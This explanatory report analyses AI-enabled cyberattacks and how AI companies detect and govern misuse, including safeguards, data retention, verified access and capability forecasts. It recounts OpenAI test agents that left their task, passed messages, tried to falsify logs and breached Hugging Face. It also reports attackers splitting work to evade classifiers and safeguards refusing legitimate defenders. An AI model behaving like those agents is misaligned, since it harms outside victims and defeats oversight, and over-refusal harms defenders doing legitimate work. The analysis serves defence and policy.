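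On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using an internal software store to leave each other messages and get into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents then overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although the responders in June had seen it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

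OpenAI's monitoring worked at least twice before the break-in, but the people who received the alerts treated them as a problem with a test. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. METR and Redwood's investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

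### Open servers, tips and other companies' disclosures

Google's investigation of exploit_agent began with the server its operators had left open, according to Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report. The FortiGate case also came to light through an open server. In both cases the attackers had already collected data from victims. Whether anyone finds such a server has little to do with how autonomous the attack is, because attackers at level 1 and level 4 can both leave one open.

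Gambit Security also recovered the records of the attacker in the Mexican case late. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online wiki, reports that the campaign lasted about seven weeks and that Gambit first disclosed it in late February, after the attacks had ended. Anthropic banned the accounts after Gambit made its claims. Those claims are the closest thing to an outside tip in any of the criminal intrusions, although Anthropic hasn't said whether it already suspected the accounts.

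Anthropic does credit a tip in a case that was not an intrusion. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, alerted the company to someone using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The public can hear a radio broadcast but usually can't notice an intrusion until the attacker demands a ransom or publishes the data, so outside tips about intrusions are probably rarer.

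Another company's disclosure can also prompt a discovery, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic's test incidents. Anthropic found the January incident at least six months after it happened. It already had complete records of every run, but nobody had checked them for such incidents.

In one case, discovery may have come before the damage. Google describes an attacker who planned to use an exploit in a wide-scale attack, and says that its own discovery "may have prevented that from happening". Google can't be certain, because nobody can observe how the attack would have gone.

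### The speed of detection

Hugging Face took two and a half days to detect the intrusion, the shortest time among the cases in the table with a clear start and end. The attackers in the FortiGate and Mexican cases each had more than five weeks before detection. Anthropic reports break-ins that took two or three hours, and the criminal in Mandiant's case collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. When attacks are this fast, detecting them after a few days does little for the first victims, though it protects later ones.

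Averaging the durations in the table would not give a typical detection time, because the table leaves out operations that nobody has discovered. Suppose the police learn of three break-ins at dental chains, which ran for 3, 30 and 50 days before anyone noticed. The average is about 28 days. If a fourth thief has been reading patient files undetected for a year, including that case would raise the average to 112 days and rising, but the police can't include a case they don't know about.

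The missing cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Extortionists reveal themselves when they send their demands, while spies usually want to keep their access. Google's *M-Trends 2026* describes espionage groups that hide in devices such as routers, which typically lack standard detection software. Mandiant's findings draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, according to SecurityBrief US's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026). The findings concern intruders of all kinds, but an AI agent installed on a router would be just as hard to detect. If it also ran on an open-weight model, no AI company would have logs of it either.

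The known start dates are probably too late as well. Investigators count from the first trace they find, and an attacker may have prepared for weeks before leaving one. Even OpenAI, whose records are much better than most victims', first dated the earliest relevant event to July, then moved that date back to the spring as it kept looking.

### Whether OpenAI's production safeguards would have caught it

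OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products, most of which were absent from the test, "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe", and gives three pieces of evidence.

OpenAI says its misuse classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. This is easy to believe, because ExploitGym asks models to exploit software flaws. But classifiers that flag the assigned work would also have flagged agents that stayed within the rules. They would have stopped the test, and with it the attack, without detecting anything unusual.

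OpenAI also tested its production set-up, which includes standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, this set-up could cut models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1 percent of its usual level. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many runs they included. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so if the same reduction had applied, up to seven might still have taken part. They would have had far less help, but one working credential on the message board was enough for others to use.

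The remaining evidence comes from a test of "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the first can carry them out. OpenAI ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This test is the most relevant because it used the real behaviour. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions. If it flagged many harmless actions, staff might have learned to ignore it.

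All three tests came after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say whether these included the tests. METR and Redwood studied a different question, how the agents behaved. It seems very likely that at least one production safeguard would have raised an alarm. It is much less certain that the alarm would have prevented the break-in, given what happened to the alarms in June and July.

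The claim is also about models that misbehave by accident, and it applies poorly to criminals. Someone who builds their own software around a model can write their own standing instructions. When auto-review asks the user to confirm a risky step, a criminal will confirm it. The classifiers remain, but an attacker can try to evade them by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

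OpenAI also says that a system it has since deployed, which monitors models' chains of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. The timing is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet more than three days before the breach and wrote openly about their plans. They also tried to falsify some of their records, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. OpenAI again gives no false-alarm rate, and the alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

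### What the companies changed

Under OpenAI's new rules, the chain-of-thought monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, at any hour for the most severe cases. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders on 27 June would therefore have been expected to pause the test by default, whereas at the time they apparently needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI has also removed the software store from its research environment and restricted internet access there. Some other measures are still in development, including a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

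Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. Google's response was similar to Anthropic's. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. It notified authorities and industry partners, and informed victims "where appropriate", which leaves unclear how many of the roughly 30 targets it told. In its later cases, it again banned accounts and shared intelligence. Bans work less well against attackers who use stolen keys, because the account belongs to an innocent customer and the attacker can switch to another key.

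In 2025 critics complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report includes indicators, such as internet addresses, for several groups. Other organisations can now check their own networks for the same attackers, but they still can't check how the attackers divided the work with Claude.

Little evidence yet shows how well the better classifiers work. Anthropic announced them in November 2025, and GTG-50029 ran for a month on stolen keys the following spring. The classifiers may have stopped many other operations that Anthropic hasn't described, so this one case doesn't show that they failed. To judge them, outsiders would need to know how many attackers they caught and how long each had been active.

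## What the cases imply for monitoring misuse

Suppose that, over a week, the dental thief asks a model how booking software stores passwords, then for a script that tests a list of logins, then for the quickest way to compress a large database. A programmer at the dental chain could make the same requests for legitimate reasons. The GTG-1002 spies relied on this ambiguity when they broke their campaign into small technical tasks.

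One remedy is to assess a user's requests together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives a similar example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes someone sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests checks each attempt separately and can't detect that the same person is still trying.

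### Keeping the records

An AI company can compare Friday's request with Monday's only if it has kept Monday's. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company discards each prompt and answer after processing them. The company can check these requests automatically as they pass through, but it can't review them later.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable class of models for 30 days. This class includes Fable, the widely available version with extra safeguards. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations. For businesses, the new policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements and offered no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

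By default, no Anthropic staff can read the records. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each time they do in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days, except flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

A 30-day retention window would have covered the three weeks that a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate spent on one stolen key. If a campaign lasted seven weeks, as the one in Mexico did, an investigator who opened the records on the last day would find only about the last 60 percent of its activity, plus anything a monitor had flagged earlier. A longer window would help with slow campaigns, but the company would hold more private material about everyone else.

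If the dental chain uses Fable to summarise patient notes, for example, an outside company now holds a month of those notes. Customers told Anthropic that when they approve another company to handle their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. The records could also attract thieves, and GTG-50020 showed that some criminals already target AI companies. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", as Axios quotes it.

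Less than three months later, Anthropic partly gave way after what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls enterprise pushback. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that lets customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse, and flags go to the customer's own staff. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. "Drops" in CX Today's title slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's help page still applies the 30-day rule to zero-retention organisations that haven't been notified that they are eligible.

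OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. This matters because a warning sent only to the account holder reaches the right party if the thief stole the dental chain's key, but goes to the thief if the thief opened the account. Large, regulated businesses are seldom fronts for criminals, but one of their employees might be a criminal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which would alert the suspect if the customer is the one under investigation.

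Customer-held records also make it harder to connect activity across customers. GTG-50029, the lone activist, switched between stolen keys. If each key's owner had stored its records under its own encryption, each would have held records of only part of the campaign. An AI company could compare alerts from different customers, but alerts that contain only a category and a severity give it little to match. Appeals are difficult too, because staff who can't see a conversation can't easily judge whether the monitor was wrong, although under OpenAI's system the customer can choose to share the relevant material.

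The published cases support the reasoning behind the 30-day rule but don't test the rule itself. None of the five groups in Anthropic's September report used a model that the rule covers.

### Whose account it is

A monitor that tracks activity over time has to link each history to someone. Three of those five groups used API keys stolen from other people, so linking histories to account holders would have attributed the groups' activity to the victims. Checking the identity of everyone who opens an account would not have exposed the groups, because the accounts belonged to real customers.

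The monitor can instead compare an account's current activity with its past activity. If the dental chain's key has been used for a year to summarise patient notes during office hours, and one night it is used to test logins at a French retailer, the chain has probably lost control of it. But honest customers change how they use their accounts too, when they launch a product or hire someone to test their security. The monitor also needs a record of the account's normal activity, which raises the privacy problem again.

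Resellers make it even harder to identify misuse by account. Anthropic describes fraudulent sellers of cheap AI access who use one stolen key until it runs out, then switch to another. A single key may therefore carry requests from many unrelated people, most of whom only wanted cheaper access. If a monitor averages their behaviour, one attacker may barely affect the result. One group, GTG-50021, sold access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model while stealing their Anthropic logins. The stolen logins then let someone else's activity pass as the customers' own.

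GTG-50020's software switched to a victim's AI keys as soon as it obtained them, but the criminal ran the later attacks on about 30 AI companies from the same infrastructure. A monitor that groups requests by infrastructure as well as by key has a better chance of recognising such a campaign. However, this grouping requires collecting more information about everyone, and it will sometimes link innocent people who share an office network.

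AI companies can also make stolen keys less useful. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved security professionals more freedom, requires members who use keys to replace them at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will bar long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut the affiliate's three weeks to one at most, unless the affiliate was still in the victim's systems and could steal the new key. Anthropic has seen malware that steals such replacements by sending each new login on an infected computer to the attacker.

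Short-lived keys require customers to change how their software logs in, and customers may lose service if a renewal fails. That may be why Anthropic starts with the accounts that would be most dangerous if stolen.

### What one company can't see

Even a perfect monitor covers only one company's models. The BOSSAI operator turned to modified models on local hardware when commercial ones refused to attack, and the attacker in Mexico used both Claude and an OpenAI model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

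BOSSAI suggests that attackers can lose capability when monitoring drives them elsewhere, since the operator had to settle for weaker models. That disadvantage will shrink as open-weight models and cheap hardware improve. For now, monitoring that forces an attacker to use a worse tool is useful, even though the attacker disappears from the company's logs and the company may count that as a success in its statistics.

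Companies can get some of the information they lack by sharing evidence with each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence about the same attack for days before either knew whose agents were responsible. An AI company could tell its competitors which internet addresses an attacker used, and a victim could tell an AI company when the attack happened so the company knows which hours of its logs to search. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and investigative findings with partners in government and industry.

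Transcripts are the most useful evidence because they show who decided what, but they are also the hardest to share because they may contain a victim's data or show other attackers how to build the same system. Internet addresses reveal little about innocent customers, but attackers can replace them quickly. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a security researcher an attacker and three others rely on that label, the researcher loses access to four services and has to find out which company made the error. A shared warning should therefore include its supporting evidence and an expiry date.

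### Ten thousand false alarms

Attackers are rare among an AI company's customers, which makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 99 attackers' accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000. Only about 1 percent of the flagged accounts therefore belong to attackers, even though the detector classifies about 99.9 percent of all accounts correctly.

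The table shows what happens if the company improves the detector in different ways, assuming a person spends half an hour on each alarm.

| Detector | Attackers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are genuine | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 102 | 5,050 hours |
| Catches every attacker | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 101 | 5,050 hours |
| Makes a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 550 hours |
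| Original, plus a second automated check | 89 | 100 | About 1 in 2 | 95 hours |

Catching every attacker would barely change the investigation workload, because it would add only one attacker. Cutting false alarms by 90% would save 4,500 hours. It would also protect privacy, because a person who investigates a false alarm reads an innocent customer's conversations.

The second check in the last row confirms 90 percent of the attackers that reach it and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent accounts. This makes the alarms far more reliable, but the second check misses ten attackers that the original detector caught. The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both tend to flag security professionals as attackers, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. The checks are more likely to make different errors if one examines a single request and the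 other examines a month of activity than if both examine the same request.

These numbers are invented, and a real company doesn't know how many attackers it has. It can estimate what share of its alarms are genuine by reviewing a random sample of them. Estimating the share of attackers it misses is much harder, because it would have to search millions of unflagged accounts for a few dozen people. A company that announces a 99 percent catch rate has probably measured it on attacks it already knew about or had staged.

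### Defenders who look like attackers

The false alarms in the example would be concentrated in some accounts. Someone who studies malware for a living may set one off every day, while a baker who asks for bread recipes will almost never do so.

Fable's safeguards are similarly uneven. When they detect a risky request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions, a figure that includes requests the safeguards were right to stop (The Hacker News, 2026). But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models, recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that the safeguards blocked security professionals from doing routine work that would not help an attacker. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, makes fewer such mistakes than Fable 5 did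 at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack. Hugging Face pointed out that the attackers were "bound by no usage policy", but stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps any passwords in the attackers' logs within the defenders' own systems.

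#### Verified access

AI companies mainly respond by checking who the defenders are and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI launched such a programme in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Approved users get fewer refusals on authorised work, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could enable real harm.

Anthropic's programme has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware, and is open to individuals with a government photo ID. Red Team Access lets organisations develop exploits and test systems through authorised attacks. It is not open to individuals, and it requires evidence such as professional accreditation. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion and mass destruction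 of data in every tier.

In the base-rate example, suppose that 20,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to security professionals and that the detector wrongly flags 40 percent of them, producing 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. If the company verifies three quarters of these professionals (15,000 people) and stops flagging their authorised work, 6,000 false alarms disappear, and about one alarm in 41 is genuine instead of one in 102. This improvement holds only if none of the people verified are attackers.

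Some attackers could pass verification. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. A member of GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security company. A professional record is better evidence of someone's security skills, which defenders and attackers largely share, than of how they will use them. Verification still gives the AI company a real name to pursue after misuse, which should deter some people.

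Others will try to steal a verified person's access. Anthropic says that some groups already target trusted-access programmes, AI vendors and evaluators to reach restricted models. This explains the stricter rules on keys and the general requirement that members accept data retention. Anthropic waives the retention requirement for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, so it may have the fewest records for some of the accounts with the loosest safeguards.

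The programmes can also fail honest defenders. In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so a company that applies after discovering a break-in may not get an answer until the intruder has gone.

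OpenAI's published figures measure the scale of its support for defenders more than the results of verified access, in which a company loosens a model's safeguards for people it has checked. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in a month. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support. SecurityBrief UK reports OpenAI's statement that its Codex Security tool contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws. Those fixes are useful, but the tool scans code, so they don't show the effect of loosening safeguards for verified users. Judging that effect would require knowing how many eligible applicants the company rejected, how many approved users misused their access, and how much faster the other approved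 users worked.

#### Results without the model

Another approach gives defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns the flaws it finds with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to turn one of the flaws into an attack. Because the tool does only one job, this removes much of the need to guess the user's intentions. But somebody has to foresee which jobs defenders will need done, and a tool that repairs code wouldn't have helped Hugging Face's investigators reconstruct the attack.

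### Blocking now or investigating later

When a breach takes two to three hours, only an automatic response or a very quick reviewer can save the first victim.

How quickly reviewers can get to a real alarm depends on how many false ones there are. The original detector's 10,099 alarms would come to about 14 an hour if they arrived evenly over 30 days. If each takes half an hour to review, seven reviewers have to be on duty day and night, which requires about 30 employees working 40 hours a week. With a tenth as many false alarms, one reviewer on duty could roughly keep up, which requires four or five employees. If a company has too few reviewers, the queue will grow, and an alarm about a three-hour breach may wait for days.

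Automatic blocking avoids the queue, but it can use only the evidence available at that moment. The first request in a campaign may look harmless, and by the time a pattern is clear, the attacker may already have the data. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block individual requests for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or taking data in bulk. A request to read through a network's list of users isn't enough evidence on its own, because administrators do this too.

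Companies can use the findings of slower detection to make faster decisions about later requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining the model's own refusals, real-time classifiers, and slower detection afterwards. If OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of its requests and the monitors consider more of its activity. If the key was stolen, however, these restrictions also apply to its owner, who has done nothing wrong.

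Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts in OpenAI's own test set to talk models into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, OpenAI still needs the other layers for the remaining 8.5 percent. The test set can also only include tricks that OpenAI already knows about or can generate.

Customers bear most of the disruption from blocking. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't seem to involve security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that uses the model directly, the task stops. An agent left running overnight could stop hours before anyone notices.

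The response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Passing a request to a weaker model does little harm to an innocent customer, so a company can do it on weak evidence. Cutting off a business's API key may take down a service that thousands of people use, so it should require stronger evidence. But if the evidence points to a break-in in progress, a few hours' interruption is probably still less harmful than letting the break-in continue.

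Later investigation is worthwhile even when it comes too late for the first victim. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. If the attacks were evenly spread, cutting the criminal off after one day would have spared about 22 of the companies. Investigators can also warn victims and look for the attacker's other accounts, which an automatic block can't do by itself. They sometimes learn more by watching before they act, but they should have a strong reason to wait, because the attacker is breaking into other people's systems in the meantime.

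Customer-held records add another delay because, under Anthropic's new system, the customer's staff decide what to do about a flag. A large bank may have someone on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, but the dental chain probably won't. It would make sense for such customers to agree beforehand that the AI company will suspend a key automatically when the signs of theft are strong.

### Machine speed as an alarm

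Agents work quickly, for long periods and often in parallel, so it seems natural to look for attackers by monitoring for those patterns. Sustained activity led to the detection of GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for multistep autonomous execution, changes of direction initiated by the model, and operations in which the model uses outside tools.

Ordinary customers also use agents, so an alarm for speed alone would flag far too many accounts to investigate. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to attackers, and that 2 million accounts, including 60 of the attackers' accounts, run agents at machine speed. About one in 33,000 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker, which is three times the rate of one in 100,000 among all accounts.

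The alarm would also miss 40 attackers. They could include the most dangerous ones, because an attack can do serious harm even when the AI has little autonomy. An example is a spy who personally directs every step of an intrusion into a ministry.

Speed is more useful for deciding which alarm to review first than for deciding whether activity is suspicious. Suppose one account is trying stolen passwords on a company's servers once an hour and another is doing it every two seconds. Both are suspicious because of what they are doing, but the second is more urgent because it may have finished by the time a reviewer has dealt with the first. Signs that an agent is running on a schedule also make an alarm more urgent, because the attack may continue while its operator is asleep.

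Machine speed can be a much better warning sign in a victim's network than at an AI company, which expects to see thousands of agents at work at any hour. The dental chain has no reason to expect a receptionist's account to run a command every 1.4 seconds at two in the morning, and it can lock the account with little disruption until somebody has phoned the receptionist. Speed will become a less useful sign if the chain gives its receptionists their own agents.

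## What the cases imply for forecasting

To decide whether to pay for night-time security staff, the dental chain has to guess how much of an intrusion attackers will leave to AI agents a year from now. Experts have published relevant judgements since 2025, but several were out of date within months.

### How quickly expert judgements aged

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes its assessment roughly every three months, so its reports show how one team's view changed. In November 2025 it reported malware that requested code or commands from a language model while running, and called the technique "still nascent". In February 2026 it wrote of "productivity gains" for attackers, and by May it was describing an "industrial-scale" use of AI models. On 8 September it had still seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia summarised those findings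 as an incremental shift, and the Google group announced exploit_agent 69 days later.

The reversal was less sudden than it appears from those dates. According to SiliconANGLE, the September edition covered the second quarter, which ended in June, so its negative finding was more than two months old when Google published it.

It is also unclear how broad Google's earlier statement was. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines, but Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, reported that it had seen no fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days. Because exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have patches, it contradicts only the broader statement. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, treats the November finding as a change from the broader statement.

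The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 has also become dated. Among recent developments, Bengio and colleagues listed attackers' use of AI tools to "assist in cyber operations", but no attack that an AI system carried out from start to finish. They also wrote that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Five months later, Unit 42 began tracking campaigns in which agents often failed but frequently recovered. The report had more than 100 contributors and went through several rounds of review, so it was bound to lag behind events. One of its charts uses data from November 2025.

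A report that something has never been observed is hard to interpret without the number of cases examined. If a security company investigates 300 break-ins and finds that a person was involved in every one, the true share of unattended break-ins is probably below 1 percent, assuming the 300 are a fair sample. This limit comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases. With only ten investigations, the limit would be about 30 percent. The press accounts of Google's September finding don't give a number like this, so readers can't tell whether unattended attacks were very rare or just hard to detect.

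Otto reports that Google considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using frameworks like exploit_agent around the world. That is almost certainly right, but it is too vague to test because it would be equally right after five such attacks or 5,000. A testable forecast would need a number, a date and a definition, such as at least 20 confirmed data thefts by the end of 2027 in which no person acted between the launch of the attack and the copying of the data.

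### Rival "firsts"

The definition matters a great deal, because several events have some claim to be the first autonomous AI attack.

| Made public | Event | What was new | What keeps it from being a fully autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | PROMPTSTEAL | Malware in real use asked a model for commands | The requests were fixed in advance |
| November 2025 | GTG-1002 | AI ran most of an espionage campaign | People approved each break-in |
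| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit | Google believes an attacker developed it with AI | Google may have stopped it before the attack |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Agents chose the victim and did everything else | No attacker ordered it |
| September 2026 | GTG-50020 | A criminal's agents found and exploited flaws without approval | The criminal handled the ransom demands |
| November 2026 | exploit_agent | Google's first sighting of attackers automating both steps | Nobody has shown who carried out the later stages |

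Whether the first autonomous AI attack came before GTG-1002 depends on whether "autonomous" means only that no person was in the loop. PROMPTSTEAL would meet that definition. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified this malware in June 2025 and attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July under the name LAMEHUG. The malware queried an open-weight model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents, then ran them without any check or human involvement. The model had almost nothing to decide, because the malware's developers had already chosen what to take and where to look.

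The May case is a different kind of first. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* is about how an attacker made a weapon, which is weak evidence of how much supervision the attack would have had.

If accidents count, the Hugging Face breach was the first to become public, but one of Anthropic's models had already entered a real system during a test in January, and Gemini had done so in May. If only attacks that someone ordered count, the first was either GTG-50020 or exploit_agent. Anthropic had disrupted all five of its groups by August 2026, and Riley dates Google's change of view to the quarter before its November report, so the public evidence doesn't settle which came first. Google claimed only that this was the first time it had identified attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. That is narrower than some headlines, since others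 may have done it earlier without Google noticing.

A stricter definition would require agents to do everything from choosing a victim to collecting the money. Nothing published about Anthropic's five groups or exploit_agent shows agents doing this. Depending on the definition, a bet made in January that a fully autonomous AI cyberattack would happen during 2026 could therefore be counted as won in July, September or November, or as still undecided.

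### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers define success beforehand and count the failures. The most useful tests come from the UK AI Security Institute.

Many of the UK AI Security Institute's tests are capture-the-flag tasks. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Each task tests a particular skill in isolation, so the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

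In the institute's first published test of Mythos Preview on this network, the model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the whole attack in three of them, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the model finished the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

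Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could easily be luck. Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because it had never been completed before and now sometimes is.

In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that gets 96.3 percent of its steps right will finish 30 percent of the time, while one that gets 98.4 percent right will finish 60 percent of the time. This is a simplification, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry. But it suggests that completed attacks could go from very rare to common while the underlying skill improves by only a couple of percentage points, so completed attacks alone may be a poor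 basis for forecasts.

#### What the tests leave out

In some respects, the tests overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. The simulated networks are small and have no defenders, whereas at a real company somebody may lock the intruder's account partway through the attack. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain, and it receives explicit instructions.

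A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. In a simulation, a failed attempt uses only computing time. At the dental chain, a failed first attempt might lead an administrator to replace every password, making the other two much less likely to work.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. The institute limits how many tokens a model can use, but a wealthy attacker can exceed that limit, and Computing reports that Mythos Preview did better with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview is also no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

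### The length of tasks

The institute also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 80 percent reliability succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model takes.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In November 2025, the institute estimated the same doubling time for cyber tasks. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The evaluator METR's results for software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

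The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that starts with a horizon of one hour.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 hours | 52 hours |

Forecasts based on the institute's two estimates differ by about a factor of two after one year. After two years, one forecast is a working day and the other is most of a working week. The institute revised its estimate after only three months, so a two-year forecast based on either figure deserves little confidence.

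Even the revised estimate may be too slow. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, though the institute said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend. But the institute's November estimate was too slow by February, and its February estimate also looked slow once the next models arrived.

### Where tests and cases agree

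In each of the campaigns that Unit 42 tracked from July to September 2026, a person got into the network and an agent took over from there. The institute's tests on simulated networks start at the same point. They matched the way many attackers later used agents, even though critics could fairly call them unrealistic for giving the model its initial access.

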